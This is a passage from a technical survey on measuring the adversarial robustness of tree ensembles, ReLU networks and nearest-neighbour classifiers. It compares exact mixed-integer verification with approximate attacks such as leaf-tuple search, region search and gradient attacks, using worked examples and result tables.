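In the three-tree example, suppose the random point is (6, 4). Binary search brings it to (3, 2), at distance 3.61. Changing the leaf in tree 1 gives (0, 2), at distance 2, and changing the leaf in tree 2 gives (3, 0), at distance 3. Both have the label B, so the attack moves to the closer point, (0, 2), and finds the radius.

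If the random point is (6, 1), binary search brings it to (3, 0.5), and the closest point in its box is (3, 0). Changing tree 1 now leads back to the input's own box, which has the label A. Changing tree 2 gives (3, 2), and changing tree 3 gives (5, 0), both farther away. The attack stops at (3, 0), a local optimum at distance 3, because no change to a single tree improves the result. Changing trees 1 and 2 together would give (0, 2) at distance 2, so the attack's result is 50% too far.

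Zhang and colleagues prove that when the attack gets stuck, any closer adversarial tuple must contain a leaf that, swapped in on its own, either produces an empty tuple or brings the box no closer to the input. In this example, it is the +2 leaf of tree 2. If every change needed to reach the closer tuple reduced the distance on its own, the attack could start with the one that most favours the adversarial label. That change would keep the adversarial label and reduce the distance, so the attack would not have stopped.

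The attack can get stuck at a local optimum, so it starts from 20 random points and keeps the best result. After it stops, it also shifts some features at random and resumes if this finds a closer adversarial point.

Each step is fast because the attack considers only trees whose boxes limit the current point's position. Changing any other tree cannot bring the point closer to the original input. On MNIST, with 400 relevant trees, each step had an average of 368 candidate tuples, and the attack took about 159 steps. Many trees share thresholds, so the implementation lets trees change together when they split at the threshold being crossed.

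The choice of neighbouring tuples is a compromise. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a narrower search that changes one feature at a time, and with a wider one that moves the point into any other leaf of one tree and lets the remaining trees change as they must. The table gives average l2 distances and times per input on boosted ensembles, without the random shifts:

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HIGGS |
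|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.229, 0.07 s | 0.181, 0.06 s | 0.011, 0.02 s |
| One tree at a time | 0.108, 0.11 s | 0.096, 0.22 s | 0.009, 0.03 s |
| Any leaf, other trees may change | 0.081, 2.37 s | 0.080, 3.93 s | 0.008, 3.17 s |

A search that changes one feature at a time does badly because reaching a leaf may require changing several at once. The wider search finds closer points but takes 17 to 102 times as long as the leaf-tuple attack.

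### Distances and times against the exact program

Zhang and colleagues also ran the exact program, two black-box attacks that use only the classifier's labels (SignOPT and HSJA), and Cube. Cube pushes a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the allowed range and keeps the change if it weakens the current label. These are the average l-infinity distances on ordinary boosted ensembles, with times per input:

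| Dataset | Exact | Leaf-tuple | Cube | Better of SignOPT and HSJA | Exact, time | Leaf-tuple, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.084 s | 0.002 s |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 28.7 s | 0.222 s |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 6.6 s | 0.007 s |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 375 s | 0.237 s |
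| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 15 min | 0.370 s |
| Webspam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 27.5 s | 0.051 s |
| Covtype | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 10 min | 0.038 s |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 52 min | 0.036 s |

The leaf-tuple attack finds closer points than every other approximate attack on all nine datasets. Its average distance exceeds the exact average by at most 25% on the six non-image datasets and by 49% to 115% on the image datasets. Some of these ratios are rough because the exact averages on the four slowest datasets cover only 50 inputs, while the leaf-tuple averages cover 500.

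The l2 norm is easier for both methods. On MNIST, the exact program takes 32.5 seconds instead of 375, and the leaf-tuple attack's excess falls from 107% to 67%.

On MNIST, the attack's final tuple typically differs from the exact one in 33 of the 400 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, to reach the exact solution, the attack would at some point have to change a median of seven of these trees at once. An attack that changed pairs of trees would therefore still miss the exact solution on many inputs. On Diabetes, where the ensemble has only 20 trees, at least half of the attacks ended in the exact tuple.

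The same study tested the approximate region-based attack of Yang and colleagues. On MNIST, its average distance was 0.983, about 70 times the exact distance and close to 1, the largest possible change to a pixel. A likely reason is that hundreds of trees cut the space so finely that the box around a training image contains little besides that image. The closest point in the box is then almost as far away as the training image. The forests that Yang and colleagues attacked had shallow trees and at most 54 features, so their boxes were probably much larger.

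Random forests were also easier than boosted ensembles for both the exact program and the leaf-tuple attack. The attack's average l2 distance was at most 7% above the exact value on all nine datasets. The exact program took 4.6 seconds per MNIST input and about 30 seconds on Covtype, the slowest dataset. These running times suggest that this mixed-integer program could have supplied the exact distances missing from the comparison by Yang and colleagues, who had considered it infeasible for forests. They had also considered their own exact attack infeasible, which is true of a plain search over leaf tuples.

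### Changing only a few features

Repeated attacks on an ensemble tend to change the same features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) used the exact program to generate 10,000 adversarial points for each of two datasets. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of those points.

The pruned search lets only the frequently changed features vary and fixes the rest at their values in the input. This makes many branches unreachable, and removing them leaves smaller trees to search. Any adversarial point the search finds in the smaller ensemble is also adversarial in the full one, because the removed branches would not have affected it. But if the search finds nothing, an adversarial point that changes a fixed feature may still exist.

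To handle this case, the mixed search runs the full search whenever the pruned one fails or exceeds a short time limit. As long as the full search finishes, the mixed search correctly determines whether there is an adversarial point within a given distance, but it does not give the exact distance to the closest one.

In the three-tree example, suppose earlier attacks changed only the first feature. The pruned search keeps the second feature at 0, which reduces tree 2 to a constant −1. If the distance limit is 4, the search finds (3, 0) at distance 3 and stops, although the closest adversarial point is at distance 2. If the limit is 2.5, the pruned search finds nothing, and the full search then returns (0, 2). A looser limit can give a worse estimate of the radius because it makes a fallback to the full search less likely.

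To choose the features, Cascioli and colleagues attack a first batch of 100 inputs and count how often each feature changes. They then test the most frequently changed 5% of features on another batch. If the pruned search misses more than 15 adversarial points that the full search finds, they expand the set to 10%, then 20%, 30% and 40%. Passing the test gives 90% confidence that the pruned search misses adversarial points for less than a quarter of inputs. In the experiments, it missed them for 6.4% of inputs on average and 11.8% at most, using about a fifth of the features.

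The next table shows the exact program on boosted ensembles of up to 50 trees. The times are for 10,000 inputs and the distances are in the l-infinity norm:

| Dataset | Full search, time | Speed-up of mixed search | Exact distance | Mixed-search distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 7.7 min | 2.3× | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.3 h | 4.7× | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| HIGGS | 3.7 h | 1.6× | 0.011 | 0.015 |
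| MiniBooNE | 2.7 h | 3.6× | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| MNIST | 20.0 min | 5.5× | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| Prostate | 11.8 min | 3.0× | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Road safety | 10.3 min | 2.0× | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Sensorless | 27.1 min | 2.4× | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Vehicle | 2.4 h | 3.1× | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Webspam | 23.7 min | 4.3× | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Although the mixed search is built on an exact attack, it overestimates the average distance by 36% on HIGGS and by a factor of more than 3.5 on MNIST. It suits tasks where any adversarial point within the distance limit will do, such as measuring accuracy under attack or producing extra training data.

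With random forests, the speed-up ranged from none on HIGGS to 7.2 times on Webspam. On HIGGS, the pruned search usually ran out of time, and 82% of inputs needed the full search as well. These forests took longer to attack than the boosted ensembles, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found. Tree depth may explain the difference. Cascioli and colleagues used forests up to ten levels deep and boosted trees up to six, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same depth for both on most datasets.

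### Searches that can stop at any time

Another way to answer the yes-or-no question is to fix a distance limit and find the highest total the ensemble can reach within it. When a positive total means another label, a negative highest total shows that no adversarial point lies within the limit.

Adding up the highest reachable leaf value in each tree gives a quick upper bound on the total. The bound can be too high because there may be no input that reaches all of those leaves. Suppose one tree gives +2 when a feature is below 1 and −3 otherwise, and another gives −3 below 1 and +2 otherwise. The bound is +4, but the total is −1 for every input.

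*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes Veritas, a search that tightens the bound by building leaf tuples one tree at a time. A partial tuple's priority is the sum of its leaf values plus the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. Veritas always extends the partial tuple with the highest priority. In the two-tree example, each leaf of the first tree is compatible with only one leaf of the second, so the bound drops from +4 to −1 after one step. This proves that there is no adversarial point.

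Because the priority never underestimates the total a partial tuple can still reach, the first complete tuple the search selects has the highest possible total. If the search stops earlier, the highest remaining priority is still a valid upper bound. To find adversarial points sooner, Veritas multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor ε below 1, which favours nearly complete tuples. A complete tuple found this way may not be the best, but it gives a real input and a lower bound on the highest total. If its total is 3 and ε is 0.5, the highest total is at most 3/0.5 = 6. Veritas then raises ε in steps, reusing its earlier work, to tighten the bounds.

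Devos and colleagues designed Veritas to improve on Chen and colleagues' method, which tightens the same simple bound by merging trees into groups. Merging takes few steps, but each is exponentially harder than the last, so the method often stalls early. It also produces an adversarial point only if it finishes.

The distance to a point found by Veritas is a poor estimate of the radius, because the search looks for a high total and tends to use all the distance allowed. In experiments by Cascioli and colleagues, with a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, its points were 0.291 away on average, while the exact average for the same kind of boosted model was 0.008. Finding the radius this way requires repeating the search with smaller limits, but each search can be very fast. For 10,000 inputs to boosted ensembles on HIGGS, Veritas took 1.4 minutes at a fixed limit, while the exact program took 3.7 hours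 to minimise the distance.

A lower bound and an attack together bracket the radius without an exact search. Zhang and colleagues report both for their MNIST ensemble. In the l-infinity norm, the merging method gives an average lower bound of 0.011 and the leaf-tuple attack gives an upper bound of 0.029. Together they take under ten seconds per input, while the exact search, which gives an average of 0.014, takes more than six minutes. In the l2 norm, the bounds are much further apart, at 0.013 and 0.072, and the exact average is 0.043.

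There appears to be no direct comparison of these tree attacks since 2024, but researchers still use the exact mixed-integer program to check faster searches. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested a 100-tree random forest and a 300-tree boosted ensemble that detect attacks in network traffic. The fast search changed one feature at a time, trying values just below and just above the trees' thresholds. It could alter only the 42 features that an attacker controls, each by at most 0.2 on a standardised scale. Both detectors still recognised 99.7% of the altered attacks. This search can miss evasions that require changing several features together, so Zaro also solved the mixed-integer program within the same limits, and the results confirmed the scores.

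## How are the searches restricted for ReLU networks, and what does that cost?

Mixed-integer programs can also compute exact distances for ReLU networks, but all the published comparisons with exact distances use small networks. Networks that classify colour photographs can have millions of hidden units, and each unit can double the number of on/off patterns. The main approximate region search therefore examines at most a few thousand regions per image, mostly near the decision boundary. On some networks it finds much closer adversarial points than the usual gradient attacks do, but no exact distances are available for networks that large.

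### The program for one region

A fixed on/off pattern makes every weighted sum and class score an affine function of the input. For the pattern at a point y, write the sum of hidden unit r as v_r·z + a_r, and let s_r be +1 if the unit is on at y and −1 if it is off. The region around y is then the polyhedron where

s_r (v_r·z + a_r) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit r.

On this region, the score of each class l is w_l·z + b_l. If the input x has class c, the closest point of the region where class l scores at least as high solves

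minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to (w_l − w_c)·z + b_l − b_c ≥ 0 and the region's own inequalities.

The attack solves this program once for each other class, with pixel values limited to between 0 and 1, and keeps the closest solution.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extend this to the layers of modern image classifiers in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and batch normalisation are affine after training, so they add no inequalities. Max pooling, which passes on the largest value in a group, adds inequalities that keep the same member the largest.

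A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to solve by hand. The units are h₁ = max(0, z₁ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, z₂ − 1), and the network returns B when h₁ + 2h₂ is at least 2 and A otherwise. The input is (0, 0), with the label A:

| Units that are on | Where the label is B | Closest such point | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | nowhere | none | none |
| h₁ only | z₁ ≥ 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
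| h₂ only | z₂ ≥ 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| both | z₁ + 2z₂ ≥ 5 | (1, 2) | 2.24 |

The robustness radius is 2. An attack that solved only the program for h₁ would return a distance of 3.

### Sampling regions near the boundary

GeoCert's outward search starts at the input and may have to cross many regions before it reaches a decision boundary. Croce and colleagues start on the boundary and try to move closer:

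1. Pick one of the other classes with the highest scores at x. Find the nearest training image that the network correctly assigns to that class, and use binary search on the line to x to find a boundary point y.
2. Sample a random point near y and record its on/off pattern. If the attack has already searched that region, skip it.
3. Otherwise solve the region's program. If the solution is closer to x than y is, it becomes the new y.
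4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has drawn 400 or 500 samples, then start again from another class.

The attack used five starting points on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10 and 15 on German Traffic Sign, a dataset with 43 classes. This limited it to 2,500, 1,200 and 7,500 regions per image, respectively.

Crossing a facet, as GeoCert does, is impractical here because many of the region's inequalities usually hold with equality at the solution. If 20 units are at their switching points, up to about a million regions can meet at the solution, and there is no quick way to tell which of them contains a closer boundary point.

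The sampling rule picks most points close to y but some much further away. If y is at distance d from the input, the sample lies at distance d·u^γ from y, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and γ is 6 or 9. With γ = 6, half the samples lie within 1.6% of d from y, but about one in six lies more than a third of d away. Four out of five samples lie on the side of y that faces the input.

In the small network, suppose the attack starts at (3, 0). Once a sample lands above height 1, both units are on, and the program returns (1, 2), at distance 2.24. A sample slightly to the left of (1, 2) then turns h₁ off, and the next program returns (0, 2), at distance 2, which is the radius. If every sample stayed below height 1, the attack would keep its starting point, at distance 3, which is 50% larger than the radius.

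The attack also saves time within each region. Its solver works on the dual problem and abandons a region as soon as the dual value shows that nothing there can beat the current best, as the nearest-neighbour attacks do. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps with an approximate solution. If that point still has the old label, the attack moves it slightly further along the line from x and checks again. The attack can therefore miss a closer point even in a region it searched, but every point it returns has a different label from x.

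The 2018 version by Croce and Hein stored the coefficients of all the inequalities and handled up to about 10,000 hidden units. The largest network in the 2019 study has 2,883,593. Storing the coefficients for a network of that size would take about 35 gigabytes with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. The newer solver avoids storing them because it uses only products of the coefficient matrix with vectors, which it computes with forward and backward passes through the network. This change and the move to a graphics processor made the solver about a thousand times faster.

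### Results against gradient attacks

Croce and colleagues compared the search with three baseline attacks. PGD takes repeated gradient steps that make the correct label less likely, and after each step pulls the point back to within a set distance of the input. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to minimise the distance plus a penalty for keeping the old label, and tunes the penalty's weight by binary search. DeepFool assumes that the affine function at the current point holds everywhere, which on a ReLU network amounts to leaving out the inequalities that define the region. It then jumps to that function's nearest boundary and repeats the process until the label changes.

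They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change them by up to a given l2 distance. An attack can only give an upper bound on this share, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The biggest differences came from an MNIST network that its developers had trained on l-infinity adversarial examples:

| l2 limit | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Region search |
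|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

With changes of size 2, the baselines fail to cause a misclassification on more than half the images, but the region search succeeds on almost every image. An earlier study took the best result of 11 attacks on the same network, and 35% of the images still withstood changes of size 1.5.

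Each dataset had three such networks: one with ordinary training, one trained against l2 attacks and one trained against l-infinity attacks. The next table gives the number of percentage points by which each attack's robust accuracy exceeded the lowest that any of the attacks found. The first number is the average over all networks and limits, and the number in brackets is the largest difference:

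| Dataset | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.1 (50.4) | 16.8 (61.2) | 31.4 (90.0) | 0.5 (5.0) |
| German Traffic Sign | 2.4 (12.6) | 1.7 (4.2) | 6.4 (11.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (20.4) | 0.4 (1.8) | 8.1 (12.2) | 0.6 (1.4) |

The region search is the most dependable of the four attacks, but others sometimes do better. On the MNIST network trained against l2 attacks, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 36.6% at a limit of 2.5, while the region search reduced it only to 41.6%, so the search missed some closer adversarial points. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better on average than the region search.

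The baselines did worst with the l2 norm on networks trained against l-infinity attacks. The small network shows one way a gradient can fail to guide an attack. Both units are off at (0, 0), so the scores do not change there and the gradient is zero. A gradient attack that starts at the input has no direction to follow, but a region search that starts from the boundary is unaffected. This example does not show whether something similar happened in the MNIST network, where PGD's random restarts should have helped it escape a flat area around the input.

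On the network with 2.9 million units, the search showed no such advantage. Its robust accuracy was always within three percentage points of that of PGD with 1,000 restarts, a difference of at most three images because the test used only 100. The experiment shows that the method can run on a network of this size, but gives little reason to prefer it there.

The region search is also slow. It took 150 hours on one graphics processor for 500 images on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours, PGD took 18 hours for each limit, and DeepFool took less than a minute. A shorter region search might often be enough, since on an ordinary traffic-sign network the results after about 15 regions were almost the same as the final ones. That network's regions were large enough to hold images that look quite different from each other, whereas the box around a training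 image in the tree ensembles of the previous section probably contains little else.

### How far exact search got

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert in 2019 on networks with a few dozen hidden units that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. They compared it with the exact method of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which describes the whole network in one program, much as Kantchelian and colleagues do for trees. Suppose a unit's weighted sum s can range from L, which is negative, to U, which is positive. The program then needs a variable p that is 0 or 1 and four inequalities for the unit's output h:

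h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ U·p and h ≤ s − L(1 − p).

The constraints force a ReLU unit's output h to equal its input sum s when the binary variable p is 1, and to equal 0 when p is 0. A unit that stays active or stays inactive for all allowed inputs doesn't need this variable. Tight bounds on the sums make the program easier to solve because they identify more of these units.

These are the averages over 128 images, along with the lower bound from Fast-Lip, an incomplete verifier that limits how fast the scores can change:

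| Hidden units | Norm | Exact distance | Fast-Lip bound | GeoCert, time | Mixed-integer, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | l-infinity | 0.191 | 0.136 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | l-infinity | 0.187 | 0.132 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | l2 | 1.555 | 1.289 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | l2 | 1.607 | 1.319 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

Both exact methods return the same distances, and the mixed-integer program is the faster of the two in every case. Fast-Lip takes about a hundredth of a second, but its bounds are 17% to 29% too low.

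GeoCert takes longer on the network with fewer units because it visits more regions. With its improved sorting rule, it explored an average of 4.2 regions per image on the 70-unit network and 15.3 on the 40-unit one. For networks of the same two sizes trained on all ten digits, the averages were 9.7 and 27.5. Seventy units allow up to 2^70, or about 10^21, patterns, so the search visits only a tiny fraction of them. For networks this small, the number of units is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends on how many regions lie closer than the radius. That number depends on training, and the penalty on large weights used to train these networks may have kept it low.

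But when a third hidden layer of 20 units brought the network to 60 hidden units, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer method finished within five minutes per image. For the five images that Jordan and colleagues report, GeoCert's lower bounds ranged from 1.36 to 2.50, while the mixed-integer method's were 1.0 or 2.0. The comparison somewhat favours GeoCert, because the mixed-integer method tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not prove a bound between them. But GeoCert also improved on Fast-Lip's bound for all five images, by 3% to 28%.

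### Fast attacks measured against proven minima

Small networks make it possible to check how close a fast attack comes to the robustness radius. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), the network has 72 hidden units and recognises 97% of MNIST digits. For ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, the study first ran the Carlini-Wagner attack. It then used a verifier called Reluplex to decide whether a closer point with that label existed, and narrowed down the smallest distance by binary search. It repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network:

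| Network | Norm | Runs finished | Carlini-Wagner distance | Proven minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six runs finished for the ordinary network in the l1 norm, too few to draw a useful conclusion from. The other averages also exclude runs that timed out, and the attack may have done better or worse on those.

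Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Carlini and colleagues found that a small initial step towards the true closest point was enough to make the attack converge to it. Random initial steps hardly helped, so repeating the attack from random positions would probably not have revealed the error. If the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for others. For one image of a 9, the proven minima were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's distances.

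Even so, the attack measured the effect of adversarial training well, because it overshot the true minimum by a similar proportion on both networks. On the 35 cases that finished for both, the average proven minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a much larger test, with about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine networks per dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and measured l-infinity distances. For each image they ran seven attacks, six gradient-based (including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool) and one using random noise, and kept the closest adversarial point. They computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, the software of Tjeng and colleagues.

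The best of the seven attacks overshot the minimum distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. In 98% of CIFAR-10 cases, the error was smaller than one brightness step of an 8-bit image. Faster settings gave almost the same averages, 4.7% and 2.0%. The fast runs took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the full experiment, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster.

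The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. At least on MNIST, three attacks predicted the exact distances almost as well as all seven: Carlini-Wagner, Brendel-Bethge and the Basic Iterative Method (a close relative of PGD). Random noise and the one-step fast gradient method barely improved the prediction.

These figures probably make the attacks look slightly better than they are. Marro and Lombardi excluded 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results because the solver did not prove a minimum, and problems that are hard for the solver may also be hard for the attacks. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak classifiers, with at most 56% accuracy.

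Other comparisons show larger errors. GeoCert's l2 distances on MNIST were on average 31.6% smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the attack overestimated the minimum distance by about 46%. Marro and Lombardi got smaller gaps partly because they kept the best result from several attacks, so one attack could succeed where another failed. They also measured distance in the l-infinity norm, and their adversarial training used PGD, which was one of those attacks. The worst failures that Croce and colleagues found were in l2 attacks on networks trained for l-infinity robustness, a combination that none of the exact comparisons covers. A gap of a few percent on small networks is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap would be on a large network with an unusual defence.

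### A guarantee for a single straight line

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the error of a simple attack. The attack computes the gradient once, at the input x, and follows that direction in a straight line until it meets the decision boundary. With two classes, let f be positive for one class and negative for the other. The attack finds the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + tν) = 0, where ν is the unit vector along which f moves fastest towards zero at x. Bisection or Newton's method can carry out this one-dimensional root search. With more classes, the attack either repeats the search against each other class and keeps the shortest line, or saves time by searching only against the highest-scoring other class.

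The end of the line is on the boundary, so t is at least the l2 robustness radius d. Brau and colleagues add a bound in the other direction. For each factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ such that every input within σ of the boundary satisfies

t/ρ < d ≤ t.

Let p be the boundary point closest to x. If x is close enough to the boundary, the gradients at x and p differ by less than some angle α, and the boundary around p stays between two parallel planes, each at distance βd from p. The line starts on one side of the boundary, at distance d from p, and must have crossed it after advancing (1 + β)d at right angles to the planes. Because the line is tilted by less than α from that direction, its length at that point is less than (1 + β)d/cos α. Setting β = cos 2α keeps the crossing within the area where the planes enclose the boundary and simplifies this bound to 2d·cos α, which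 gives ρ = 2 cos α.

The formulas of Brau and colleagues give the widest guaranteed range at ρ ≈ 1.46. If the line has length 1, the radius is then between 0.68 and 1. σ is about 0.135 times the smallest gradient near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative, so the guaranteed range is wider when the boundary is flatter.

The bound can also certify inputs. For any distance ε below σ, an input whose line is longer than ρε has no adversarial point within ε. This follows from the bound when the input is within σ of the boundary, and an input farther away already has a radius larger than ε.

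The proof assumes that f has derivatives of every order, that the boundary is bounded and that the gradient is never zero on it. Assuming a bounded boundary is harmless, since changing f far from all realistic inputs can make it true. But a ReLU network has kinks wherever a unit switches on or off, so it doesn't have derivatives of every order. Brau and colleagues reply that the network can be treated as an approximation of a smooth function that meets the conditions. This doesn't determine how large σ is. A smooth function that follows a kink closely must bend sharply there, which makes its second derivative large and σ small.

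The guarantee can fail without smoothness, as it does for the two-unit network, whose boundary has a corner at (3, 1). At the input (2.9, 0.999), only h₁ is on. The gradient points directly right, and the line along it meets the boundary after 0.1. But the closest boundary point is about 0.046 away, up and to the right, where both units are on. The distance along the line is therefore about 2.2 times the shortest distance, although ρ never exceeds 2. Moving the input straight towards the corner shrinks both distances in proportion, so the guarantee fails however close the input is to the boundary.

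Finding σ for a real network would require the gradient and second derivatives everywhere on the boundary, so Brau and colleagues estimate it from experiments. If that estimate is wrong, certificates based on it may be wrong too.

### Ranking attacks without exact distances

Complete verifiers have become much faster since 2019, mainly by running branch and bound on graphics processors. But they usually check whether an adversarial point exists within a fixed distance. For large image classifiers, researchers still compare attacks with each other rather than with the robustness radius.

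The most extensive comparison is *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, the benchmark treats the smallest distance that any attack found as the ideal attack's result.

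An attack's score depends on the area under its curve of robust accuracy against distance. Let ε₀ be the distance at which the ideal attack has flipped every image. The score is

(accuracy × ε₀ − the attack's area) / (accuracy × ε₀ − the ideal attack's area),

where "accuracy" is the network's accuracy without an attack. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%.

Suppose two correctly classified images have best known distances of 1 and 2. The ideal area is 1.5 and ε₀ is 2. An attack that finds distances of 1.2 and 2 has an area of 1.6, so it scores (2 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.5) = 80%, although its average distance is only 7% too large. Suppose also that the first image's true radius is 0.8, but no attack found it. Measured against the true radii, the attack would score 67%, and an attack that matched the best known distances would score 83% instead of 100%.

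The best attacks score close to the ideal of 100%. In the l-infinity norm, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and tries several target labels scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. In the l2 norm, the best score on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%. Because no attack reached 100%, a lower-ranked attack must have found a closer point for some images, which supports Marro and Lombardi's practice of running several attacks and keeping the best result.

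The same attack can score very differently in different implementations. In the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for the adaptive PGD attack scored 90.9%, but one library's version scored about 26%. That version restarted the attack five times by default and used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller distances. In the l2 norm on ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2%, while another library's version, with a different loss function, scored 95.9%. A baseline's weak result may therefore reflect its settings more than its method, which is also a reason for caution about the older comparisons with Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

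The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues included only gradient-based attacks, so it does not show whether a region search would find closer adversarial points on these networks. If one did, the best known distances would shrink, and the scores of attacks that had missed those points would fall.

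## What does an approximate search prove about a classifier's robustness?

An adversarial point within a given budget proves that the input does not keep its label under every change up to that budget, however crude the search that found the point. An approximate search that finds no such point may have missed one, so proving robustness requires a lower bound on the robustness radius that is larger than the budget.

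In the line example, the 3-NN classifier's robustness radius at the input 0.5 is 2.5. With a budget of 3, the nearby-cell attack of Yang and colleagues and QP-greedy both fail, because the best points they find are 3.7 and 3.2 away. A user who took either failure as proof would call the input robust at 3, although a change of 2.5 is enough to flip the prediction.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same asymmetry for text classifiers, where the attacker tries a finite list of paraphrases. A paraphrase that flips the label proves the classifier is vulnerable, while a failed search shows only that no paraphrase on the list flips it. They recommend reporting every failed search together with the procedure used.

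If an approximate search fails on all of n independently drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all inputs, which is about 3% for n = 100. Testing more inputs lowers this bound, but the bound applies only to that search. A better search might still succeed on all 100 inputs.

### A lower bound for k above 1

In 2019, Wang and colleagues extended their bisector bound for 1-NN to larger k. Suppose there are two classes, A (the input's label) and B, and k is odd, so a majority takes h = (k + 1)/2 votes. For an A point a and a B point b, let C(a, b) be the distance from the input to their bisector, or zero if the input is already closer to b.

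Suppose a move changes the label to B. At least h of the k nearest training points are then B points, so at most h − 1 are A points. Let b be one of the B points among the k nearest. Every A point outside the k nearest is at least as far away as b, so the input has reached or crossed the bisector between that A point and b. At most h − 1 A points are exempt from this, and the move is shortest if they are the ones with the farthest bisectors. The move is therefore at least as long as the hth largest value of C(a, b) over all the A points. Call this value D(b).

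The same holds for at least h different B points, and the largest D(b) among any h of them is at least the hth smallest overall. This gives

ρ ≥ hth smallest over b of ( hth largest over a of C(a, b) ).

With k = 1, h is also 1, and the formula reduces to the 1-NN bound. For the line example, h = 2, and the distances are:

| B point | Bisector with 0 | Bisector with 1 | Bisector with 4.5 | Second largest |
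|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.95 | 3.2 |

The second smallest number in the last column is 2.5, which here equals the radius. A user who has only this bound and the nearby-cell attack knows that the radius lies between 2.5 and 3.7. The user can then prove that the input is robust at a budget of 2.4 and not robust at 3.7, but can't tell whether it is robust at 3.

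The computation needs one distance for each pair of an A point and a B point, regardless of k, so it stays practical for large k. For more than two classes, Wang and colleagues treat all classes other than A as one. The bound remains valid because A wins whenever it has a majority, but it may become looser because A can also win without one. With k = 5, for example, two votes are enough if the other three go to three different classes.

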